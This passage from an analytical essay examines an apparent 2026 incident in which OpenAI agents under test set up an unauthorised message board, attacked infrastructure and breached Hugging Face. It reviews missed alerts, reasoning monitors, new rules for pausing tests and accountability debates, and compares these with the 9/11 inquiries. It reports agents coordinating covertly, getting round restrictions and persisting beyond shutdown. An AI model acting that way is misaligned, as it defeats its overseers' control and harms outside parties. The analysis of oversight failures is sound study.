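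The second step was incomplete. OpenAI's indicators for ordinary intrusions raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but the company had no agreed list of AI misbehaviour that required somebody to raise the alarm. It began to draft one only after the breach, and the list now includes unauthorised coordination between agents. The team that saw the message board in May therefore had the right fact but no instruction to treat it as important, much like the CIA staff who briefed their director on Zacarias Moussaoui's flying lessons.

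For the third step, OpenAI already had an unusually well-suited tool. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company used other software to search that text for signs of deception or cheating. It monitored many training runs and most of the coding that agents did inside the company, but not these tests. OpenAI says that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too favourable, because during the investigation OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitoring software better at recognising this type of behaviour.

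Staff had twice learned of the message board without more monitoring, though more would have helped. The process failed between the third step and the fourth. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

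OpenAI has since written rules on who must respond to such alerts and who may stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Following that rule takes little imagination. Staff could have applied it on 27 June to something they only half understood. A wrong guess would have delayed a test, whereas TEPCO would have had to pay for a sea wall. But the executives' reply to the two employees suggests that they saw even a delay as a serious drawback.

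Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts they had dealt with that month, and how many had come to nothing. If escapes were as common as the unnamed employee suggested, people may have become used to them, as NASA's managers became used to foam striking the shuttle.

### "Rogue" agents and managers' decisions

Some critics think that any discussion of what the agents wanted or expected is a distraction. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that OpenAI's managers set the goals and the safeguards. They propose calling the incidents "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held to account. They warn that an investigator who starts with the model's behaviour risks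 making the company's defence for it.

Nguyen and colleagues' best evidence is the decision to resume the tests on 7 July, two days after staff had found that agents controlled part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. When it later restored the instructions and controls that its customers' versions have, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' claim that nobody has shown the agents to be uncontrollable. They also find it telling that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, though the dismissals alone don't establish OpenAI's reasons.

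Nguyen and colleagues' chronology is less reliable in places. They mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, but METR counted those between 8 and 13 July, on a board that did not exist in June. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June were therefore not watching that many agents. Nguyen and colleagues also say that about nine weeks passed between the first observation and the point when OpenAI "finally pulled the plug". That is correct if counted to 29 July, when the company found and shut down one last copy of the model, but it had begun stopping the tests ten days earlier, after a little under eight weeks.

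Branch similarly calls the breach a "foreseeable governance failure". He wrote on 30 July, before OpenAI published the record of missed alerts, so he relied on the general warnings and the company's choice of test conditions. The later evidence has strengthened his case.

"Rogue agent" appeals for some of the same reasons as "failure of imagination", because neither phrase names a person who could have decided otherwise. But the agents' behaviour still matters for preventing a repetition. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders treated the problem as a conventional security failure. They closed the hole, changed the credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was competent by ordinary standards, but it failed within days because they had not asked why the agents were looking for holes or whether the agents were sharing what they found. Part of the reason for the behaviour was training.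 OpenAI's investigators discovered that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round restrictions. People designed that training, so an inquiry can both explain the behaviour and hold managers responsible.

### Investigators with subpoenas

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to publish any of this. California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that the laws apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. The public therefore depends on what the company chose to release. In early November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that nearly everything known about the breach still came from OpenAI's report, a report by METR and Redwood, a Hugging Face post and one conference talk.

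At that time, a US Senate subcommittee, a coalition of state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, were investigating. California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened their own inquiries. Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

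Officials with subpoenas can ask for records that METR's team did not have, such as the executives' emails and the log of every alert in June, but they may lack the technical means to explain the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a search of the training data for similar incidents. An inquiry with both subpoena powers and technical access could establish whether the decision of 27 June was careless or a reasonable response to one alert among many.

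### Twenty-five years after the attacks

While those inquiries were starting, the House intelligence committee was finishing a year-long review of the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, which had made the original finding. In July 2026 the committee held a public hearing on the next generation of threats. Elise Stefanik, who helped to lead the review, said that using aircraft as weapons had "seemed far-fetched at the time", then asked whether it had been, given that al Qaeda had already used a boat to attack the warship USS *Cole*. She blamed a failure of imagination among policymakers, police and intelligence agencies. In opening statements published by the committee, she and the chairman, Rick Crawford, named artificial intelligence among the new dangers.

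Stefanik did not mention the officials who had imagined such an attack. She also wanted the United States to "take preemptive moves to thwart our adversaries", but did not say how to tell which imagined dangers justify such moves. Marieke de Goede warned about this step from imagining a danger to acting against people.

Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, made a more exact comparison in testimony to the House, which the committee quotes in its review. He too spoke of a "failure of imagination" before the attacks, but he meant that the government had been unable to "connect information scattered across institutional seams", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report*. The 9/11 commissioners had called that a failure of management. Buchanan's description also fits OpenAI well, because one team had seen the message board in May and the people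 responding in July did not know it was there.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) at the Flight 93 memorial in Pennsylvania and dated it 31 August, five days after OpenAI and METR published their reports. Crawford said the reforms after 9/11 had largely succeeded in helping to prevent another attack of that size. This is hard to test, because the country had not suffered a terrorist attack of that size in the decades before 2001 either. The committee does acknowledge that the evidence is difficult to assess because successes in stopping attacks often stay secret while failures make the news.

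Gizmodo estimates that about a tenth of the 56 pages concerns AI. In the passages it quotes, the committee warns that AI could make it "significantly easier for any rogue actor, including terrorists" to carry out more destructive attacks, and that people could misuse biological knowledge to develop harmful agents. The committee also wants the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster to keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. These passages are about people using AI as a weapon. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody had chosen the target, so an agency looking for hostile users would not have found any.

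Gizmodo complains that the review discusses AI at length but proposes nothing. It asks what specific measure the United States could take to prevent an AI disaster and answers, "It's a mystery." As evidence, it quotes two consecutive sentences, supposedly chosen at random, in which the committee says that policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists and that the agencies must speed up their own use of AI. Two sentences are a poor sample of a document with 20 recommendations, but the complaint does fit these two, which warn officials of a danger without giving them an indicator to look for.

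Crawford told the families at the memorial that the country should not wait for another catastrophe "to expose the vulnerabilities we can see today". In a statement released by the House Intelligence Committee, he asked his colleagues never to stop asking whether the country was prepared for "the threat we have not yet imagined". It is much easier to act on visible vulnerabilities than on unimagined threats. OpenAI's staff, for example, could see an unauthorised message board on 27 June and had the power to stop the test.
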